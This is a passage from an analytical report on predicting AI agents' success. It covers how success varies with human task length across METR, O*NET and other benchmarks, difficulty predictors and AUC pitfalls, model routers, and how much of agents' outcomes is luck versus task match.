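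In 11 of the 22 job families, the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Several of these families have few ratings, so this is limited evidence that task length doesn't predict success in them. For legal work, for example, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.46. Nine of the 11 intervals include the overall slope of 0.27, and only those for healthcare practitioners and food preparation suggest a flatter slope. None of the 22 families has a slope close to METR's.

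### Three explanations that don't fit

The difference in subject matter doesn't seem to explain the contrast with software benchmarks. When software work comes in the form that Mertens and colleagues used, success declines with task length about as gradually as it does for all tasks, with a fall of 0.29 in the computer and mathematical job family.

Pooling the models doesn't explain the gap either. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to each model separately, and few were steeper than the combined curve.

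METR's set includes tasks that take a few seconds, on which agents almost always succeed, while O*NET has none that easy. This explains little of the difference between the two sets' results, because leaving out the shortest tasks only changed the refitted slope from 1.08 to 0.99. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't explain it either, since most of the O*NET tasks take between one and ten hours.

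### Errors in the reported durations

METR timed people on most of its tasks, while Mertens and colleagues asked the raters how long each task would take. Random errors in these estimates flatten the curve, because some tasks recorded as long are really short.

To see how much this matters, Mertens and colleagues started from a slope of 1.08 and added random errors to their durations. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large. But their simulation treats the reported durations as exact before adding the errors. If the reports already contain errors, the true durations are less spread out than the reported ones, and smaller errors have the same effect. On a logarithmic scale,

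fitted slope ≈ true slope × (1 − variance of errors / variance of reported durations)

The reported durations have a variance of about 0.44 in log₁₀ t. Errors in them with a variance of 0.33 would be enough to reduce 1.08 to 0.27. The median error would then be a factor of only 2.4.

METR's experts are only slightly more accurate. If 80% of their guesses fall within a factor of 4, as METR estimates, their median error is a factor of about 2.1. If the raters were equally accurate, their errors would have halved the measured slope, and the true fall would be about 0.54 per tenfold increase in duration. Errors in estimated duration are therefore a more serious problem than Mertens and colleagues suggest, but they probably don't explain the whole gap.

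### Which tasks got in, and who judged them

Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save a worker at least 10% of their time, and kept 63% of the catalogue. GPT-5 then wrote a scenario of about 150 words for each task and checked that a model could complete it in text, using only the information supplied. This probably removed more of the difficulty from long tasks than from short ones. If a job takes a week because a worker has to search files and interview colleagues, the scenario has to supply what the worker would have found.

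The raters may also have been consistently more lenient on long tasks, which could explain the result. Random mistakes couldn't, because raters would have to misjudge 43% of the answers to make a fall from 60% to 13% look like one from 60% to 53%. In one five-minute task, preparing three restaurant bills, a rater noticed that a model had split the price of the calamari wrongly. A task rated at a week was to design a nine-month leadership programme. Nobody can check in a few minutes whether such a programme would work, so a well-organised plan may pass.

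In software, agents' work has passed automatic tests much more often than human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, mostly on missing tests, documentation and formatting. The issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

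The choice of judge can therefore change a horizon substantially. In its later study of maintainers' decisions, METR estimated a 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. With a slope of 2.3, the chance of success on a 1-hour task would be 45% as judged by tests and 12% as judged by maintainers. Both horizons are rough because the tasks covered a narrow range of lengths.

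In these results, success rates are lower under human review, but the slope against task length is not necessarily different. In the O*NET data, raising the standard from "acceptable" to "better than an average worker" cut the success rate from 60% to 27% but left the slope almost unchanged, at 0.21. A demanding reviewer is therefore a reason to lower the forecast for tasks of any length.

Agents also did worse on the messier of METR's longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored these tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, whereas writing a good research paper might have 9 to 15. A forecast of success based on length alone is therefore probably too high for most office work.

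### Steps that depend on one another

The most plausible explanation for the rest of the gap is that human time measures different things in the two studies. METR wants each task to be one connected piece of work, and its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. It would count a thousand separate 1-hour mathematics problems as a 1-hour task done a thousand times.

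In the O*NET study, the model wrote one answer of at most 700 words whether the task would take a person five minutes or a week, so a longer task gave it few extra opportunities to make a fatal mistake. Mertens and colleagues offer a mathematical model of this kind. If the number of steps that must all go right grows as t^γ, where t is task length, the slope of the success curve is proportional to γ. If γ is near zero, a longer task has hardly any more such steps, so the curve is nearly flat.

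Models' success at answering questions about a video also depends only weakly on the video's length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a fall of roughly 0.5 in log-odds per tenfold increase in length. METR suspected that irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of that portion, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. METR suggests that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. Video length also differs from human working time, because a person can skip through a video.

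METR decided not to calculate horizons for a benchmark if most models' log-odds of success fell by less than 0.25 per doubling of task length. The O*NET slope is 0.08, so it would fall well below this threshold. Competitive programming passed with a steeper slope than METR's own tasks, perhaps because its longer problems are also harder in other ways. Not all software benchmarks show this pattern, though. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to the job's price, which should reflect the hours involved.

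If connected steps matter, success should also fall with task length in long agent runs outside programming. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests this with 108 professional tasks that agents do on a computer screen, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models plotted completed any of the longer ones. If the tasks under 45 minutes average about half an hour, the log-odds of success fall by at least 1.3 for each tenfold increase in length. These durations are also human estimates, so success can fall with length even when task times are estimated.

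That slope is rough because each group has so few tasks. The 500-step limit may also have stopped some agents during the longest tasks, although GPT-5.5 did about as well with 150 steps as with 500. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) found a similar decline for eight models on 120 tasks. It measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution and compared tasks only within families of similar ones.

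None of this proves that the extra steps cause the failures, since longer tasks may be harder from the first step. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a curve fitted across tasks can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Success by length in real use

In January, Anthropic (2026) published success rates by task length in its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its models. The sample was a million conversations in the Claude app and a million requests through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Most involved Claude Sonnet 4.5.

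On the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, according to Anthropic's full report. If the two groups average half an hour and five hours, log-odds fall by about 0.6 for each tenfold increase in task length, which is between the O*NET slope and METR's. The line fitted to the API data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. The line for the app falls so slowly that it would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. METR's horizon for the same model is about 2 hours.

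These curves are hard to compare with a benchmark's. Claude estimated both how long each task would take a human and whether it had succeeded, so errors in the time estimates may have flattened the curves here too. People also choose which tasks to give an AI. If they bring only the long tasks that look promising, the success rate on long tasks will overstate the chance of success on an arbitrary one. In the app, they can also correct the model as it works, which turns a long task into several shorter ones.

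Success seems to depend about as much on the user as on the task's length. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was still about 4 points after adjusting for the task, model, country and type of use. In the O*NET data, a task would have to be about four times as long to lower success by that much. Practice may explain the difference, or people who get poor results may stop using Claude.

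### When length is worth using

Task length helps predict success when later steps depend on earlier ones, a definite check decides the outcome, and the tasks differ widely in length. The engineer's bugs meet the first two conditions, and bugs ranging from ten minutes to a day would meet the third. For a report or plan that a model writes in one pass, the average success rate on similar documents is a better starting point, and task length should change that estimate by only a few percentage points.

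A horizon measured on one kind of work shouldn't be applied to another. In 2025, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. That gap is out of date, since leading agents now complete 79 to 83% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, one of the benchmarks behind it. METR also had only overall scores for OSWorld and assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks, so the estimate didn't test whether length mattered. METR has since reported a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world.

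Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting how difficult tasks are for AI against how long they take humans before relying on horizons from a new benchmark. A delegator can do a similar check with a record of past tasks. With results from thirty tasks whose lengths vary as much as those in the O*NET study, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.6. That is precise enough to distinguish METR's slope of 2.0 from zero, but not the O*NET slope of 0.27.

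A study could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time on the same O*NET tasks. It would first time people doing the tasks, to replace the reported durations with measured ones. The same models would then attempt each task twice, once by writing an answer to a summary and once as an agent with the original files and tools. Every result would get both raters' judgments and a score from a detailed checklist. If success fell more steeply with task length only in the agent runs, the number of connected steps would be the likely cause. If it fell more steeply as soon as the study used measured durations or the checklist, the flat curve would be due more to how Mertens and colleagues measured time or success.

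The study would also need some of the tasks that GPT-4 screened out, and several runs of each task to show how much of the outcome is chance. With about 300 tasks, it would estimate each slope to within roughly 0.35, enough to tell 0.27 from 1.08. At the O*NET average of 10.6 hours per task, timing one person on each would take about 3,200 hours, roughly a quarter more than the human attempts for METR's first set took.

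## Do forecasts hold for new tasks, new benchmarks and new agents?

No agent has tried to fix the engineer's bug, no benchmark covers her project, and her agent may be only weeks old. Predictors trained on past results usually do worse under these conditions. How much worse depends partly on the measure, and Krsteski and Meyer argue that the usual measure, AUC, can be high even when a predictor has no information about the tasks.

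### A high AUC with no knowledge of the tasks

Forecasts from the Rasch model rise with A − D, ability minus predicted difficulty. For a random successful run (1) and a random failed run (2), which may come from different agents,

AUC = P(A₁ − D₁ > A₂ − D₂) = P(A₁ − A₂ > D₁ − D₂)

If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, D₁ − D₂ is zero and the AUC is the chance that the agent that succeeded is stronger than the agent that failed, with ties counted as half. Suppose one agent completes 80% of a set of tasks and another completes 20% of the same set. The strong agent then produces 80% of the successes, and the weak agent produces 80% of the failures. When a random success is paired with a random failure, the forecasts rank the pair correctly 64% of the time and tie 32% of the time, so the AUC is 0.80.

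Krsteski and Meyer tried several assignments of difficulty on real results from 17 benchmarks:

| Difficulty given to each task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own fitted difficulty (oracle) | 0.937 |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same for every task | 0.715 |
| Another task's difficulty, at random | 0.610 |

The benchmark average scores 0.806 although it doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Random difficulties do worse than a constant because they partly obscure the real differences between agents.

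Krsteski and Meyer had the forecasts of Ge and colleagues in mind, but their objection applies only to the method's absolute score on SWE-bench Verified, 0.841, and not to its improvement over the baseline's 0.718. The baseline uses each agent's average success rate, which amounts to giving every task the same difficulty, so differences in ability between agents can't explain the gain. Differences between benchmarks can't explain it either, because the test used only one.

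A cleaner solution is to calculate the AUC for each model separately, so that predicting the model's average success rate for every question scores exactly 0.5. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this for 15 language models on 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning it needs, how unusual it is and how long it would take a person. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicted each model's success from these 19 numbers. The table gives average AUCs, weighted towards the more accurate models.

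| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Text embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The three predictors do almost equally well on familiar tasks, but on new benchmarks the ratings predict best and the embeddings do no better than guessing. Ge and colleagues also found that ratings carried over best. However, each question has a single answer, and some of the AUC may come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones.

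### Ranking tasks within a benchmark

Krsteski and Meyer's own test removes the influence of both the agent and the benchmark. They fitted Rasch difficulties to 415,470 results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks, including coding, mathematics, web navigation and office work. Within each benchmark, they then subtracted the average difficulty and divided by the standard deviation. The predictor must estimate this standardised difficulty, z, for tasks whose results are withheld from it.

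They scored it by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted difficulties with the order of the fitted ones. For n tasks without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks. It equals 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The most unusual of their features measures how uncertain a small model is as it reads about the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning from a description of the task, its environment and the available actions. Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open-weight model, then reads that reasoning and assigns a probability p to each possible next token. Its uncertainty at that point is the entropy,

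H = −Σ p log p

which is 0 when one token is certain and 1.39 when four are equally likely. The predictor uses summaries of the entropy over the whole text, such as its average, spread and slope. The full set of features adds four more small models, the disagreements between them, embeddings, and facts about the benchmark and the structure of the description. By Krsteski and Meyer's estimate, these features take about 4 million tokens for 100 tasks, compared with 100 million for running agents ten times on each.

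| Features | Similar tasks in training | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Entropy, one small model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| All features | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Entropy predicts difficulty better than length does, but the advantage is small on an unseen benchmark. The 0.23 is also an average of widely varying results. A second comparison tested several regression methods on the full features. Ridge regression averaged 0.28 on unseen benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the predicted order was probably useless or even backwards on some of them. A random forest did best of the methods on familiar benchmarks, at 0.48, but worst on unseen ones, at 0.13, presumably because a more flexible method learns more of each benchmark's peculiarities.

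Better features might improve the forecasts. Krsteski and Meyer did not use ratings like those of Ge and colleagues, or the reference solutions and tests that improved them. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which describes a larger collection by the same team, offers slight evidence that better features help. When training included similar tasks, embeddings of the instructions alone reached a rank correlation of 0.26 within benchmarks, and adding the reference answer and other descriptions raised it to 0.30. *Messier* also shows that rank correlation needs the same precaution as the AUC, because the full description scored 0.51 across all benchmarks together, but the benchmark average alone scored 0.47.

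### Choosing among ten tasks

Suppose the engineer has ten bugs and wants to give the agent the one it is most likely to fix. Suppose also that the agent would fix a randomly chosen bug half the time, and that the bugs' difficulties are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5 units, the spread that Krsteski and Meyer's worked examples imply for SWE-bench Verified. The table shows what she could expect from rankings of different quality.

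| Ranking | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (of 45) | Chance of fixing the top pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 22.5 | 50% |
| Description length | 0.10 | 24 | 55% |
| All features, unseen benchmark | 0.23 | 26 | 62% |
| All features, similar tasks in training | 0.40 | 29 | 71% |
| Perfect | 1 | 45 | 95% |

If the correlation is 0.23, the bug at the top of her list would on average be between the fourth and fifth easiest of the ten. The ranking is useful if she must delegate one of them anyway and it takes almost no effort to produce, but the correlation is far too weak to identify a bug that the agent will almost certainly fix.

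A ranking also doesn't tell the engineer whether even the easiest bug is above her threshold, because that depends on how hard the whole project is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives some grounds for optimism. Its ratings had an average calibration error of 0.04 on new benchmarks, against 0.11 for embeddings. However, if forecasts are too high on one benchmark and too low on another, the errors can cancel in a pooled figure, so that figure may understate the error on her one project.

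The definition of success can change between benchmarks too. On a set of legal tasks in *Messier*, agents passed every check in 0.17% of runs but at least half of them in 30.28%. Someone who needs every requirement met should expect far fewer successes than someone who can use a partly correct draft, even with the same task and agent.

### What large misses can reveal

A task that turns out much harder or easier than predicted may have something wrong with it. To find such tasks, Krsteski and Meyer subtract the predicted difficulty from the fitted difficulty. A large positive difference can mean that the task is impossible as written or that its tests reject correct work. A large negative difference can mean that models memorized the solution in training. An OpenAI audit that they cite found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often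 failed.

Two tasks from the audit illustrate the method. Both are bugs in the web framework Django. OpenAI had criticised the first for leaving out necessary information. Agents fixed it only 9% of the time, and its difficulty was predicted to be 0.05 standard deviations above average but was 1.46, a miss of +1.41. OpenAI had discussed the second as a case of memorisation. Agents fixed it 72% of the time, and the miss was −0.56, meaning it was easier than predicted.

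Both signs are as expected, but the examples are weak evidence for the method. The predictor gave both tasks the same difficulty, 0.05, so the pass rates alone would have distinguished them just as well. A miss of −0.56 also isn't unusual, because with a rank correlation of 0.4, more than a quarter of all tasks should be at least that much easier than predicted.

The check also needs agents' results on a bug, so it can't warn the engineer about a new one. But it can help her clean up the record she forecasts from. If several agents failed to fix an old bug that looked easy, she should read its tests before concluding the agents can't do that kind of work.

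### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

Lu and colleagues' routers levelled off well below the oracle even on queries like those in their training data. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested routers on kinds of query missing from training. They used RouterBench and a similar collection, SPROUT, each of which combines six or seven families of prompts, such as school mathematics or programming exercises. They removed one family at a time, trained the routers on the rest and tested them on the missing one. When only accuracy counted, no router beat the best single model.

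The nearest-neighbour router shows how this happens. When the training data included every family, more than 95% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own family. When that family was removed, about 80% came from one other family, whose results were rarely the best guide to choosing a model. Averaged over 13 weights on cost, the router's utility on RouterBench was 0.6615, compared with 0.6618 for the best single model.

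Replacing text embeddings with the activations of a small open-weight model raised that score to 0.7007. Almost all the neighbours then had the same answer format as the prompt, either multiple choice or free text. Text embeddings scored 0.6974 when only neighbours with the same format as the prompt were allowed, so format explains most of the gain on RouterBench, but much less of the gain on SPROUT. The activation-based router of Varshney and colleagues also beat the best single model on both collections when cost was taken into account.

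Much of this improvement comes from predicting cost rather than success. On RouterBench, using activations only to predict cost gave 0.6965, while using them only to predict success gave 0.6754. On SPROUT, however, predicting success mattered more. A router may therefore save money on unfamiliar work, but this study gives no reason to expect the router to complete more of that work than the best model would. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered each prompt once.

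Applying forecasts from short exercises to agents' work is harder still. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained routers on eight models' results on 7,080 coding exercises, each answered in one response. They tested the routers on 2,919 similar exercises and on agentic tasks, such as repairing real repositories over many steps.

| Policy | Short exercises | Agentic tasks |
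|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| ACRouter | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Logistic regression | 47.3% | 19.6% |
| RouteLLM (BERT version) | 47.2% | 21.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Random choice | 38.8% | 31.3% |

The logistic regression router scored 3.5 points higher than Opus on the exercises but 37.5 points lower on the agentic tasks, where it did worse than choosing a model at random. This is probably because cheap models are nearly as good as expensive ones at short exercises, and better at some kinds. Kimi-K2.5 solved 36.7% of the exercises, not far behind Opus, but only 18.8% of the agentic tasks. The simple routers seem to have kept choosing cheap models, since they cost $10 to $17 on the agentic tasks, compared with $89 for Opus.

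Zhou and colleagues' ACRouter keeps learning while it works by checking and storing each result and consulting the ten most similar earlier tasks before it chooses the next model. However, its lead over Opus is small. Zhou and colleagues report 176 agentic tasks, but the percentages in the table fit whole numbers of successes out of 112, which would make the lead six tasks.

They also report an updated run in which GPT-5.4, one of the eight models in the pool, completed 132 of 176 tasks (75%). The two sets of tasks may not be identical, but if they are comparable, always using GPT-5.4 would have beaten every router and nearly matched the oracle, whose score comes from older runs.

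### Agents that nobody has tested

A new model has no past successes for a router to learn from, and no ability estimate until someone runs it on a few dozen tasks of known difficulty.

Even then, the forecasts assume, as the Rasch model does, that the difficulties stay the same for new agents. But real agents can differ in what they find hard. In the earlier example, 30 agents had fixed only bug X and 10 had fixed only bug Y, which made Y 1.1 units harder than X. If ten newer agents fix only Y, the split becomes 30 to 20 and the gap shrinks to 0.4. This also changes the forecasts for the older agents, even though those agents have not changed.

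*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* avoids this by rating difficulty against written descriptions of each level and measuring a model's ability from its own results. Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for natural-science knowledge, so it should correctly answer about half of the questions at level 4.3, as long as they don't demand a higher level of any other ability. Adding other models to the data doesn't change its score.

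However, the scale needs harder questions as models improve. The best models in the study still often succeeded at level 5, the highest. On new benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, which answered 84% of all the questions correctly, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, which answered 71% correctly. The study attributes part of the drop to a shortage of questions that strong models fail.

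Forecasts also go out of date quickly. Krsteski and colleagues took the best result on each programming task by any model released so far and averaged these results over tasks and benchmarks. Between 2024 and 2026, the average rose from 0.17 to 0.80. For office and professional work, it was still only 0.57. The best agent can differ from task to task, so any single agent may score lower than these averages, but a forecast from 2024 would still be far too low for a current coding agent.

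By a rough calculation, if time horizons double every 3.6 months and the slope is 1, the best agent's odds of success on a given task also double every 3.6 months. A 70% forecast for the login bug, below the engineer's threshold of 84%, would rise to 82% after one doubling and 90% after two, or about seven months. If she kept using the old forecast, she would still be fixing such bugs herself after delegating them had become worthwhile. Rerunning a fixed set of old bugs whenever the model or scaffold changes would update her estimate of the agent's ability, as long as the set still contains some bugs that the new agent fails.

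## Is one score per agent enough, and how much is chance?

Even an up-to-date ability score assumes that every agent finds the same tasks hard. In practice, three things decide whether an agent fixes a bug. The first is shared difficulty, meaning that some bugs are hard for all agents. The second is match, meaning that some bugs suit one agent better than another, perhaps because its model learned more about the programming language. The rest is luck, since the same agent may fix a bug on one run and fail on the next.

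Repeated runs can separate shared difficulty, match and luck. In an invented example, several agents each fix half of a set of bugs. If the runs' results were unrelated, two runs at the same bug would both succeed 25% of the time. Instead, two runs by different agents both succeed on 37% of the bugs, and two runs by the same agent on 42%. The rise from 25% to 37% comes from shared difficulty, and the rise from 37% to 42% comes from match. Without luck, an agent's two runs would both succeed on 50% of the bugs, so the remaining 8 points are luck. The full 25 points are the total variance in the outcomes, of which shared difficulty makes up 48%, match 20% and luck 32%.

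The kinds of forecast differ in what they can capture:

| Forecast | Shared difficulty | Match | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Partly | No | No |
| One ability score and one difficulty score | Yes, if other agents have tried the task | No | No |
| Predictor trained on one agent's results | Partly | Partly | No |
| Agent's own estimate before the run | Partly | Possibly | No |
| First steps of the run | Partly | Partly | Possibly |

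A router that ignores cost can beat the best single agent only by sending some tasks to other agents that are more likely to succeed on them. Chance limits the accuracy of any forecast made before the run, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.

### What repeated runs reveal

METR runs each agent six times on each task. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, all six runs would agree on only 3% of them.

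Suppose GPT-5's chances on the three groups are 100%, 0% and 50%. A forecaster who knows only the tasks' length gives every task 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who knows the exact chances scores 0 on the first two groups and 0.25 on the third, an average of 0.083. Luck therefore accounts for a third of the variance, and better forecasts could in principle explain the other two thirds. Even the perfect forecaster's AUC would be 0.94, because it gives successes and failures in the third group the same 50% forecast.

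Retrying also helps much less than it would if the runs were independent:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, independent runs | Chance with the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 66.6% |

Half of all first attempts fail. Two thirds of those failures are on impossible tasks and one third are on even-odds tasks, so a second attempt after a failure has a 1/3 × 1/2 = 17% chance of success. After two failures, the chance is 10%. An engineer who needs a 38% chance before delegating a bug in the internal tool should therefore not retry the same agent after a failure unless she has changed something. One success raises the chance of another to 83%, which is useful to know for a task that comes up every week.

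The equal thirds are a simplification. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all six attempts 53% of the time, so some of the "certain" tasks probably involve luck too. But luck is greatest when the chance of success is 50%, and the tasks with mixed results may not all have that chance. If their chances were 20% or 80%, the perfect forecaster's score would be 0.053 instead of 0.083.

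Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets in METR's wider data were unanimous, against an expected 60%. The 83% is higher than GPT-5's two thirds because the wider data includes many tasks that were far too easy or far too hard for the system attempting them.

Shared difficulty alone could produce much of this agreement, so their Model 2 also allows for match. Given a system's ability and a task's difficulty, the model predicts a chance of success p̃. It then lets the pair's actual chance vary around p̃ with a variance of

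ρ p̃(1 − p̃)

where ρ is the correlation that remains between two runs by the same system at the same task. The total variance in outcomes left over after ability and difficulty is p̃(1 − p̃), so match makes up a share ρ of it and luck makes up 1 − ρ. If ρ were one third, for example, a prediction of 50% would mean that the actual chance was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Luck varies with the work

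GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon suggest that chance accounts for less than half of the variance, but the share differs between benchmarks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports that on one agent benchmark, about a third of agent-task pairs had both successes and failures when repeated.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. The standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word. Over 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that the best possible Brier score is about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11. For an agent that fixes 60% of the bugs, always forecasting a 60% chance of success would score 0.24, so luck would account for nearly half of the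 variance in outcomes. This calculation assumes that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another, and a server fault that spoiled many tasks in the same run would make the estimate too high.

Scientific work may involve more luck. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published research findings and scores their conclusions from 0 to 100. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give.

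Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured luck more systematically. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. They tested 432 configurations on four tasks, varying the information in the instructions, the use of reasoning, requests to check the answer, the time limit and the model's size. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. That share isn't directly comparable with the third for GPT-5, because this study varied the agent's configuration over a few tasks, while METR's figure is for one agent on many tasks.

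The instructions ranged from the task description alone to a full recipe, and this difference in information had a larger effect than the time limit or the size of the model. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. If the same is true of software, the engineer may improve her odds more by rewriting the bug report than by paying for a larger model. She should also base her forecast on the version of the report the agent will receive.

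### The case for one score

One ability score per agent can't reflect how well an agent suits a particular task. Rasch models, which use only one score per agent, still reach AUCs above 0.9 on past results, partly because they separate strong agents from weak ones.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the rescaled abilities in their model almost exactly reproduce METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.996. However, both are single-number summaries of the same results, so their agreement doesn't show whether a second number would improve the forecasts. One of the conditions Nguyen and Fithian list for a time horizon to be meaningful is that a single number is enough, and they assume that this holds.

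*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a plausible reason for one ability to dominate. Language models all begin by learning to predict internet text, and the paper suggests that this shared objective outweighs later training. It checked the assumption on five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The argument is weaker for agents because they depend more on later training and on their scaffolds.

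*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out what must be true for one score per agent to be enough. If an agent's total number of successes contains everything that its results can reveal about its ability, then there must be only one ability, and the Rasch model must hold. Success on any two tasks should then be positively correlated across agents. If strong agents fail a task that weak agents complete, someone who thinks one score is enough will suspect the task's tests, while someone who thinks each agent needs a profile of several scores may conclude that the task needs a skill the strong agents lack.

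A single score also needs less data than a profile of several abilities. Forty well-chosen runs can place an agent on one scale, but measuring each additional ability requires tasks that depend on it. With few results, errors in estimating the profile could cancel out its advantage.

### The case for a profile

The broadest test on agents comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. They extended the Rasch model with terms for match. The log-odds of success on a benchmark are the sum of

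- a constant and separate effects for the task, the model and the scaffold
- an effect for each pairing of task and model
- an effect for each pairing of task and scaffold
- an effect for each pairing of model and scaffold.

They then calculated the reliability of rankings, which is the share of the variation in measured ability that would persist under new conditions. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents facing new tasks within a benchmark, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models when the scaffold could change too. Changing the scaffold could also change which tasks a model solved without raising its overall score, so success depended partly on the match between agent and task.

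One score works less well across benchmarks. Ranking models by their results on a single benchmark had a projected reliability of about 0.44, compared with 0.75 when the same number of tasks came from nine benchmarks. By Hardy and colleagues' formula, that difference means the benchmark-specific part of a model's ability varies about as much as the part that carries over to other benchmarks. A general score therefore leaves out a lot when the engineer's project is unlike the benchmarks used to compute it.

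Scoring an agent on several abilities can help even within a single kind of work. Doing so made adaptive testing of Meta's data-analysis agent more accurate because, as She and Lin explain, the method could choose questions on abilities that earlier questions had covered poorly. The advantage shrank as the test grew longer, and the study measured total scores, not success on individual questions.

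But like Rasch difficulties, statistical profiles can change when new models arrive. Two studies that applied the same kind of analysis to language models months apart found different sets of abilities. An alternative is to define the abilities in words before looking at results.

### Demand scales and ability profiles

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* takes this approach, in four steps:

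1. **Write the scales.** Eighteen scales describe what a question demands. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take. Levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can meet a demand at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and so on.
2. **Rate the questions.** GPT-4o reads the description of each level, with three examples, and rates every question on every scale. A story that tests whether the reader notices a character's false belief might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people.
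3. **Measure the model.** For each scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that failures are less likely to have another cause. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. Its ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 18 abilities form its profile.
4. **Forecast a new question.** Comparing the question's demands with the profile gives a rough forecast. For a more accurate one, the researchers train a predictor on the ratings and the model's own results.

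A profile adds a way to compare a model's abilities with a task's demands. R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small DeepSeek model, has abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model answers 90.5% of that set correctly. It answers only 13.3% correctly on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5.

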